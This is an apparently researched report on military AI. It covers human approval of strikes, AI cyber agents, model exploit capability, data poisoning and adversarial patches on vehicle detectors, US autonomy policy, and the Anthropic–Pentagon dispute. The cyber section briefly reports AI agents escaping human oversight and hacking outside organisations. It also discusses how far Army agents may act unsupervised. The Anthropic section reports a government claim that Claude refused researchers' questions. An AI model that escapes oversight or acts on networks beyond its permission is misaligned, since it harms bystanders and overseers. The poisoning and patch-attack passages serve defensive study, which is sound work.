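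| Use | Time to decide | Loss of communication | Civilians | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA in air combat | Seconds to minutes | Likely, through jamming | Airliners may be nearby | Drone cannot fire without a link |
| Air defence against drones | Seconds to a few minutes | Possible, but crews are near their weapons | Airliners above, people below | Approvals may come too late in a large raid |
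| Mine clearance | Hours or days | Normal under water | Merchant ships in the lane | Little cost |
| Submarine hunting | Minutes to hours | Normal for underwater craft, less so for ships and aircraft | Fishing and merchant ships nearby | Usually affordable |

Naval searches generally leave a person more time to think than air operations do, but their communications are worse. A warship under missile attack, though, has as little time as an air base.

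The rule would be hardest to follow during a drone raid. If 100 drones are 200 seconds away and an officer needs ten seconds to judge each one, the officer can approve only 20 shots. Five officers could cover the raid if no drone was judged twice. Defenders would want to approve a group, such as every small drone in one sector for the next three minutes, and then supervise. Group approval is reasonable in closed airspace but much more dangerous beside a civilian airport. Automated defences have shot down friendly aircraft.

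For a CCA, the rule's main drawback appears when the link fails. A drone that returns home with its missiles has harmed nobody, but it may have left the pilot it was supposed to protect alone against several enemies. This will matter much more to an air force in a war than in an exercise, which is a good reason to decide on the rule before a war starts.

Requiring human approval for each explosion adds almost no burden to mine clearance, but it protects people less than it seems to. A diver who checks each target can prevent the destruction of, say, a pipeline valve that looks like a mine. The greater danger to merchant crews is a mine that the classifier marked as a rock, which the rule doesn't cover because nobody has proposed to blow it up. The earlier Indian example had the same problem, because the officer saw only the three of the forty vehicles that the software had selected. To protect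 ships, a navy would also have to limit how many mines the software may miss and send people to inspect a sample of the objects it classified as harmless.

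## What does AI change in military cyber operations?

India's task force had to advise on "defensive and offensive needs including counter AI needs". In cyber operations, that covers three jobs: using AI to protect the military's own computer networks, using AI to break into an opponent's, and protecting the AI inside its drones, cameras and headquarters from tampering. The third job calls for different skills because an opponent can fool a camera's software without touching a network, for example by putting a printed sheet on a car roof.

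### Defending networks

A large network records millions of events a day, such as logins, file transfers and connections. Defensive software mostly looks for unusual patterns in these events, the approach India's task force discussed in April 2018. Language models now let analysts query the records in ordinary English. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) quotes Captain Ryan Brown of US Army Cyber Command as saying that the Army's new tools let one analyst "act as many". Garrett writes for the command and gives no measurements.

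The command is also training agents, which are AI programs that take a series of steps towards a goal. It set up Task Force Lexington to do this in April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Each agent learns a job that soldiers already do, such as data engineer or host analyst, and must qualify before its first mission. About ten people train the agents, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*. The agents practised in an isolated environment before the command let them onto the Army's part of the Pentagon network.

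Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). He did not describe the task or the agent's errors. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that its monitoring platform detects malicious activity at a rate of roughly 90 per cent (The Vanguard USA, *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*). As with the mine classifier, false alarms matter too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a million harmless events a day would produce 1,000 false alarms.

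### Attacking them

An attacker usually has to find a flaw in some software, develop a way to use it (an exploit), and then move from the first machine to the one they are targeting. Defenders look for the same flaws in order to fix them, so an AI model that finds flaws well helps both sides. Which side gains more depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the system's owner installs the fix.

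A published fix for a software flaw can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Armed forces are more exposed to such attacks than most users, because a warship or an aircraft may have to wait for its next maintenance period to be updated, while a browser can update itself within days.

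Attackers already use such tools. Researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, the US Air Force's cyber commander, said in August that AI had cut the time needed for reconnaissance and exploit development from months or years to "minutes and seconds", according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*.

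American forces are also preparing to use AI for attack. Eubank listed attacking networks among his agents' missions. In spring 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), set up a joint task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Neither command has published results for its offensive agents, so the best public evidence on attack comes from tests of commercial models.

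### How long a task can a model finish?

In the June 2026 speech that announced RAID, Air Chief Marshal Knighton said that AI's "time horizon" on cyber tasks was doubling every four or five months. He named no source. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how many hours a human expert would need for them, but Knighton described his chart as showing that AI takes less and less time to complete tasks.

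His figure probably comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, as estimated in February 2026. AISI staff gave models self-contained problems in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

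At that rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year:

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 94 minutes. With the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, it would grow only 2.8-fold. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, using a 50 per cent success rate. The estimated doubling time therefore depends a good deal on the method, though every recent estimate is in months.

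AISI's measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer use them to find the model's limit. AISI also capped the amount of text each model could process, so its results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from these models.

Longer exercises are closer to a real operation. In one built by AISI, an attacker has to complete 32 steps on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. But the attacker started inside the network, and nobody was defending it. So although Knighton's figure fairly summarizes progress on such tests, it is a poor guide to how soon AI could get through a defended military network.

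Newer models can do more. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. At launch, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

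The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. It solved none in the hardest group and did not break into any fully hardened target. The model may therefore still be unable to break into the best-protected military systems, but it did find new flaws in a widely used database and a current mobile phone, and armed forces use many ordinary products like these.

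### The HAWK result

Anthropic's July 2026 result on HAWK measured a different ability, mathematical research. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or piece of software comes from its stated sender. An international team that included Leo Ducas designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

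Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy dismissed the central idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

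In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company describes the effect as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers express strength as a power of two. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

The attack takes about 67 million times less computation than experts had believed possible. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect a working system.

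The result is well supported because Anthropic published code that carries out the attack. It can't be used to estimate a success rate, because Anthropic chose its strongest findings to publish. Anthropic's warning that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve is more worrying for a defence ministry. Someone who can forge digital signatures can make a false order or a malicious software update look genuine, and military equipment often stays in service for decades with its original cryptography.

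AI can also find results faster than people can check them. In the same project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model took about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that the result was right.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Companies can monitor who uses a closed model and cut off anyone who misuses it. They cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run their own copy and remove the safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the capabilities of closed ones.

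Epoch AI, a research group, estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber ability. It based the estimate on when the best closed models had matched the score of GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, on an index of cyber tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a lag of four to seven months for an earlier version, GLM-5.2. The lag was shorter on isolated tasks and longer on simulated networks, where a model has to keep to a plan over many steps.

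A single test can give a misleading picture of the lag. GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models of the day at finding known flaws, Axios reported, but trailed two of them at developing exploits. The US government's test centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of six and a half months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long.

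Uren (2026) argued as early as June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting access to the strongest closed models irrelevant. He overstated how close the open models were to the closed ones, but a force that updates some of its equipment once a year cannot make much use of the closed models' six-month lead.

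### Fooling a vehicle detector

Suppose an army has software that labels each vehicle in drone pictures as a civilian car, a military truck or a tank. An opponent can corrupt the pictures or labels the software learns from before the army uses it, which is called data poisoning. The opponent can also change what the camera sees without altering the software, which is called a deceptive input.

To poison the training data, an opponent might put a coloured square on some of the pictures and relabel everything in them as military trucks. The software could then learn that the square means "military truck". Later, a civilian car with the square on it might appear on an officer's screen as a target, which would undermine the rule of distinction without anyone in the army making an obvious mistake.

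In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch institute TNO tested data poisoning on a set of 1,456 pictures and found it harder than earlier work had suggested. When they altered a fifth of the training pictures, the attack worked at most one time in ten. When they altered 40 per cent, it worked about half the time at best, but the software's score on ordinary pictures fell from 94 to 72, which any competent test would have revealed. The data set was small and they tried only one kind of poisoning, so a subtler method might need fewer altered pictures.

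A ministry can guard against poisoning in three ways. First, it can record where every picture came from and who labelled it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that ready-made models and data sets from public websites increase the risk. Second, it can keep a private set of test pictures that no supplier has handled. Third, it can scan the training data. Liezenga and colleagues trained a program to compress and rebuild normal pictures, then looked for areas it rebuilt badly. Given one clean and one tampered military picture at random, the program rated the tampered one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time. Because it looks for visible patches, it would miss a picture whose only fault is a false label.

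Deceptive inputs have worked better in tests. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, put printed patterns on the roofs of civilian cars under a street camera. Their detector reports a car when its confidence is above 0.50. The patterns lowered its average confidence from 0.83 to 0.01, so it effectively stopped detecting the cars. Extra training on pictures from the same street raised the figure only to 0.38.

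Wang and colleagues then retrained the detector with the background blacked out in some pictures, so that it had to learn from the cars themselves, and with random patterns placed on the cars, so that it learned to ignore such patterns. Its confidence with the printed pattern rose to 0.75. In digital tests, an attacker who knew about the defence could still lower it to 0.62, and to 0.48 with the most effective method tested.

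A ministry should avoid relying on one camera, because a pattern designed to fool a daylight camera does little to hide a warm engine from a heat sensor or a large metal object from radar. Testers can try to deceive each system before it enters service and after each update, since the new version may fail in new ways.

Tampering also threatens the software that defends networks. Brian Hermann, who buys cyber tools for the Pentagon's network agency, said in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* that poisoned AI could respond wrongly to an attack and that opponents might hijack it. If the software can disconnect machines, an opponent who fools it can make an army disconnect the computers at its own headquarters.

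### When defence has seconds

Suppose malicious software doubles the number of infected machines every minute. If an analyst takes ten minutes to study the first alert, 1,024 machines will be infected by then. Software that disconnects the first machine within a minute limits the infection to two machines at most. Requiring a person to approve every response would mean losing most of the network, so the debate is mainly about which responses to approve in advance.

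| Automatic response | Whose system | Cost of a false alarm | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection or hold back a file | Own | A delayed message | Wide |
| Isolate an office computer | Own | An hour's lost work | Wide |
| Lead an intruder to a decoy | Own | Little | Wide |
| Isolate a server that air defences rely on | Own | Loss of radar data, perhaps during a raid | Limited; usually a person's decision |
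| Disable the machine an attack comes from | Someone else's | Harm to a bystander, or a diplomatic crisis | Disputed |

The widely accepted responses are confined to the defender's own network and are quick to undo. Even so, the US Army is cautious. Eubank said in October that a human was in the loop for all the agents' work, and a board in his command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. He wants to loosen the limits gradually. For him, the open question was "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

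Hermann described a gradual transition. At first, people would approve each defensive rule that AI writes. Once they trusted the rules, some would take effect immediately. People would then keep control by deciding in advance which machines the software may disconnect, for how long, and who can reverse a disconnection. These limits resemble those a pilot sets for a drone, except that a mistaken disconnection is usually much easier to repair than a missile strike.

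Eubank's figures show how hard supervision could become. The agents check in with human staff every day. If an agent really does six months of an analyst's work in two days, each daily check covers about three months of human work. Nobody can read that much in a day, so the checker has to sample it or rely on other software, and may end up only approving a summary.

Acting on someone else's network is disputed partly because attackers often work through machines they have already broken into. If an attack on an army came through a hospital's server in a neutral country, software that disabled the server would stop the attack but might also cut doctors off from their records. States also disagree about the law. In 2018 Britain's attorney general rejected the idea that a specific rule of sovereignty forbids such intrusions, while France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that entering French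 systems without permission can violate French sovereignty.

The need to act quickly is a much better argument for disconnecting one's own machine than for striking somebody else's. Isolating an infected machine stops the spread and gives a person time to find out who owns the attacking server. Supporters of automatic counter-attack can reply that an attacker whose machines survive will try again. A flood of traffic from thousands of machines is a harder case, because disconnecting does what the attacker wanted. Even then, filtering the traffic or asking network operators to block it is usually less dangerous than breaking into the machines that send it.

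An agent might also break into outside networks without an order. The Vanguard USA, citing DefenseScoop, mentions incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. Eubank said none of his agents had strayed. A ministry that wants to keep its agents on its own network should block their access to other networks rather than rely on instructions.

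### Where a cyber review should stop

A task force cannot list the military's cyber tools as it could list aircraft types, partly because the important tools are commercial. A model that helps an army find flaws may also serve banks and software companies, and the GenAI.mil Task Force brings similar general-purpose models into ordinary units. The Pentagon has no right to inspect all of these models. The NSA wants access to every AI model but depends on a voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, expects the line between government and industry operations "to blur" (MeriTalk, *Federal Officials*).

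The tools also change during a review. AISI got markedly better results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the one it had tested weeks earlier. At the pace AISI measured in February 2026, the length of tasks that models can handle would double during a five-month study like India's.

The same attacks threaten civilian systems, including the power, ports and telephone networks that armed forces depend on but defence ministers do not control. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) reports the chairman as saying that the developer of the most advanced model had shared it with roughly 50 large companies so that they could fix flaws first. A small water company near an air base would probably not be one of them. In India, the National Cyber Security Coordinator had seats on both the task force and DAIC, which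 gave the two bodies a link beyond the defence ministry.

Finally, damage can spread from a network to whatever relies on it. The US Army's network supports its communications and troop movements, and a false software update could disable radars, drones or, in the worst case, part of a nuclear warning system. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes five regional meetings where states raised concerns about the combination of AI with cyber operations, dual-use tools and insecure supply chains.

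A review could set a workable limit by listing actions instead of tools, covering what software might do without asking, such as disconnecting a machine, changing a radar's settings or entering a foreign server. For each one, the reviewers would ask who owns the system, what else depends on it and how quickly someone could reverse the action. The list would stay useful when the models changed, and it would show where the ministry needs the agreement of a power company or a foreign government before an attack begins.

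## Must a human decide when a weapon kills?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the main American rule for drones, missiles and guns. It allows the Pentagon to build and use a weapon that selects its own targets if senior officials approve the weapon or it falls under one of four exemptions. Many people wrongly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. It does not cover cyber operations, so it places no limit on what an AI agent may do inside a network.

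### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mainly requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone can exercise that judgment long before the weapon picks a target. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that people must be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but need not control it by hand. Under that reading, even the jammed drone described earlier could meet the standard if the officer who launched it had first checked the valley for civilians.

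The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon's update for repeating the phrase from the 2012 version without making it clearer, and a Pentagon official quoted by DoD ManTech called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Some flexibility is reasonable because a ship's gun firing at a missile and a bomber attacking a town need different rules. But a standard this loose gives investigators little basis for judging an officer's conduct after a bad strike.

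Some other requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch functions on and off.

Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review, which has two stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon.
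2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

If the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially after officials approve it, it has to go through both stages again. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

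The four exemptions from the review cover much of what armed forces want. They apply to semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, supervised weapons that defend drones, and weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only those that attack objects, so a gun that selected people as targets would need the review even if it only guarded a base.

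The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that proposes targets to an officer therefore probably falls outside it, even when the officer approves nearly all of them. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg News later reviewed the document and described it in an article that NDTV republished. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person starts each action. A new chapter on the future forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely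 autonomous systems".

The chapter is a forecast and gives no new permission, since the directive already allowed such weapons. It still matters because officers use doctrine to plan and train. It warns them against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for attacks in their area whatever tools they use.

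Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice. But the official did not explain which decisions are critical, so it is unclear how much the assurance covers.

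In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text was still the latest public version in early December. The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to publish the update, so a newer version may exist in secret.

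The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version of the directive might contain. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop can do both. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable but never uses the phrase "human judgment". The Pentagon could therefore drop the directive's best-known words and still comply with the memorandum, though nothing suggests it has decided to.

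Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that the update was needed partly because of "the lessons we learned in Iran", according to The Cipher Brief. He expected the policy to recognise different levels of risk and to change more often. Risk levels could improve on a single undefined standard. The Pentagon could, for instance, let robots destroy mines with little supervision but require individual approval for any strike in a town. Frequent changes are harder to defend, since crews and their lawyers need time to learn a rule before they apply it.

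At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst described the planned growth of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of drones. The Pentagon wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal year 2027, about 244 times as much. Ernst said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Her concern is understandable, since three officials must personally approve each new type of autonomous weapon that is not exempt.

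The group may get far less than that. The administration put $53.6 billion for drone production into a separate budget package, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and most of the group's increase appears to depend on that package. In November, Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion for the group in the regular budget, about 13 times its 2026 budget but only a twentieth of the request.

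The Pentagon also wants a permanent headquarters for these weapons, and on 30 September Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team building it plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying targets worth more than the weapons used on them. The mission statement does not mention human judgment, but the directive applies to every combatant command, so it would bind this one too.

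The president can create the command himself, but according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate must confirm its commander, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need a law. If Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the team's memo.

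### What senators want to put into law

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June to put much of this one into law, as part of its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

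- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an action
- have a fail-safe that gives people manual control
- supply enough data for people to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- comply with international law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The bill would also write the senior review into law and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Democratic leaders on defence wrote most of the framework, and the Republican majority accepted it.

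The list is much more specific than the directive, but it doesn't settle the case of the jammed drone. A drone with a stop button meets the requirement for a way to end an action, but the operator can't use the button once an enemy has cut the radio link. Little would change if Congress means only that the drone must carry the equipment for stopping it. If Congress means that someone must be able to stop the weapon throughout the attack, the drone would have to turn back when it lost contact.

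The requirement to keep records might do the most good, because investigators could see what the software showed an officer, what it left out and how long the officer looked at the information. Without records, they would have to rely on people's memories to decide whether anyone exercised judgment.

According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Congress had not settled the defence bill by mid-November, when Senator Tim Kaine predicted that lawmakers would resolve it together with defence spending. There was no sign of a final law by early December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names the total budget and the response to renewed military action against Iran as the hardest disagreements. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. If the bill has not become law by then, the new Congress will have to start again, though probably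 with more support for limits on the Pentagon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no statute in force, the most direct challenge to the Pentagon's position has come from Anthropic, a supplier whose terms barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance. In February 2026 Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to remove those limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its own work and its contractors' work.

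Bloomberg reported that Anthropic considers AI not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and believes humans should make the final decision to use force. The concern about reliability could become outdated as models improve, but the requirement for a human decision would apply even to a perfect model.

The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. Michael told senators that Anthropic had questioned whether forces used its software inappropriately in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He also said the company's terms ruled out uses the department wanted, including battlefield management and directing interceptions. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted a clause allowing all lawful uses. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026),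 the government also gave the courts evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it warned that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Anthropic sued over the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

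The two rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority in Washington held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, and that this was enough of a risk even without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required such intent. The courts also disagreed on the facts, since the Washington majority saw a failed contract negotiation where the California judge had seen punishment for speech.

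The Washington ruling leaves one designation in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors and that the Pentagon had not followed proper procedure. On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) argued that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

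The rest of the administration has been less strict than the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief reported in May that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had overruled the designation for the National Security Agency's contract, and that the revised contract restricts the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data. On 3 December, Anthropic and five other companies met with the president's AI task force about controls on their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

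Both sides have serious arguments. A commander cannot plan an operation around software that might reject a command halfway through, and voters can remove a government that misuses AI, a power they don't have over a company that withholds it. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from another supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that under the Washington ruling, the government might treat a logistics company as a supply chain risk for refusing to send employees into a war zone without protection.

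OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits sound very close to the ones Anthropic refused to drop, which makes the dispute harder to interpret. The contract wording may differ, or the Pentagon may object more to a supplier that questions particular operations than to the limits.

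A company's terms are a weak way to keep humans in control of weapons, because they bind only that company's customers. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The courts have decided what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that refuses, but not whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

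### What is known about AI in the Iran war

Bloomberg and Air Chief Marshal Knighton both said that American forces used Anthropic's tools in the war against Iran, but much less is known about how people supervised the software. The Pentagon has not published how many targets the software proposed, how many of them officers rejected, how long officers spent on each, or how often the software was wrong.

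A strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Whether AI played any part in the strike has not been publicly established. American forces were using AI in the same war, but that does not show that it contributed to this strike, because people have often attacked the wrong building without using software.

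Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help prevent targeting errors. For example, software could compare each proposed target with public maps and alert a person if a map showed a school where a military database listed a barracks. This use of AI is attractive because a false alarm would take up only a few minutes of someone's time. The check would work just as well if people had chosen all the targets.

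### How well people supervise machines

The Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British defence ministry's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

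Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case a suspected missile was real. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

People supervised the weapon in both cases. The crew that fired on the Tornado was in the loop but lacked the time and information to disagree with the software, while the second crew had lost track of which decisions they had left to the software. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot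 units. With that many flights, even a very low error rate could kill friendly crews.

Experiments have found the same tendency to go along with a machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told them the instruments were reliable.

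Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions from software. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20. The radiologists' task resembles an intelligence analyst's, since both interpret ambiguous images that software has already labelled. The comparison is limited because no real patient depended on the answers, and military staffs usually have more than one person check a target.

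People can also trust a machine too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. People who knew more came closer to the right level of trust. This supports thorough training for anyone who approves targets, since a short introduction might leave them in the group that trusts AI most.

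### Thirty-six seconds

Suppose that software proposes 100 targets an hour and one officer has to review them all:

3,600 seconds ÷ 100 targets = 36 seconds per target

In that time the officer can look at a picture, read a label and a confidence score, and press a button. To follow the rule of precaution, the officer would also have to find out how old the picture is, who else uses the building and whether a strike at night would kill fewer people. If these checks take three minutes, the headquarters needs five reviewers. If they take 20 minutes, it needs 34 and loses much of the saving in staff that made the software attractive.

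A headquarters could instead divide the time unevenly. Spending 10 seconds on each of 90 easy targets would take the officer 15 minutes, leaving four and a half minutes for each of the 10 hard ones. This is sensible if someone can tell which targets are hard. But if software sorts them and an old database lists a school as a barracks, the software would probably classify the school as an easy target.

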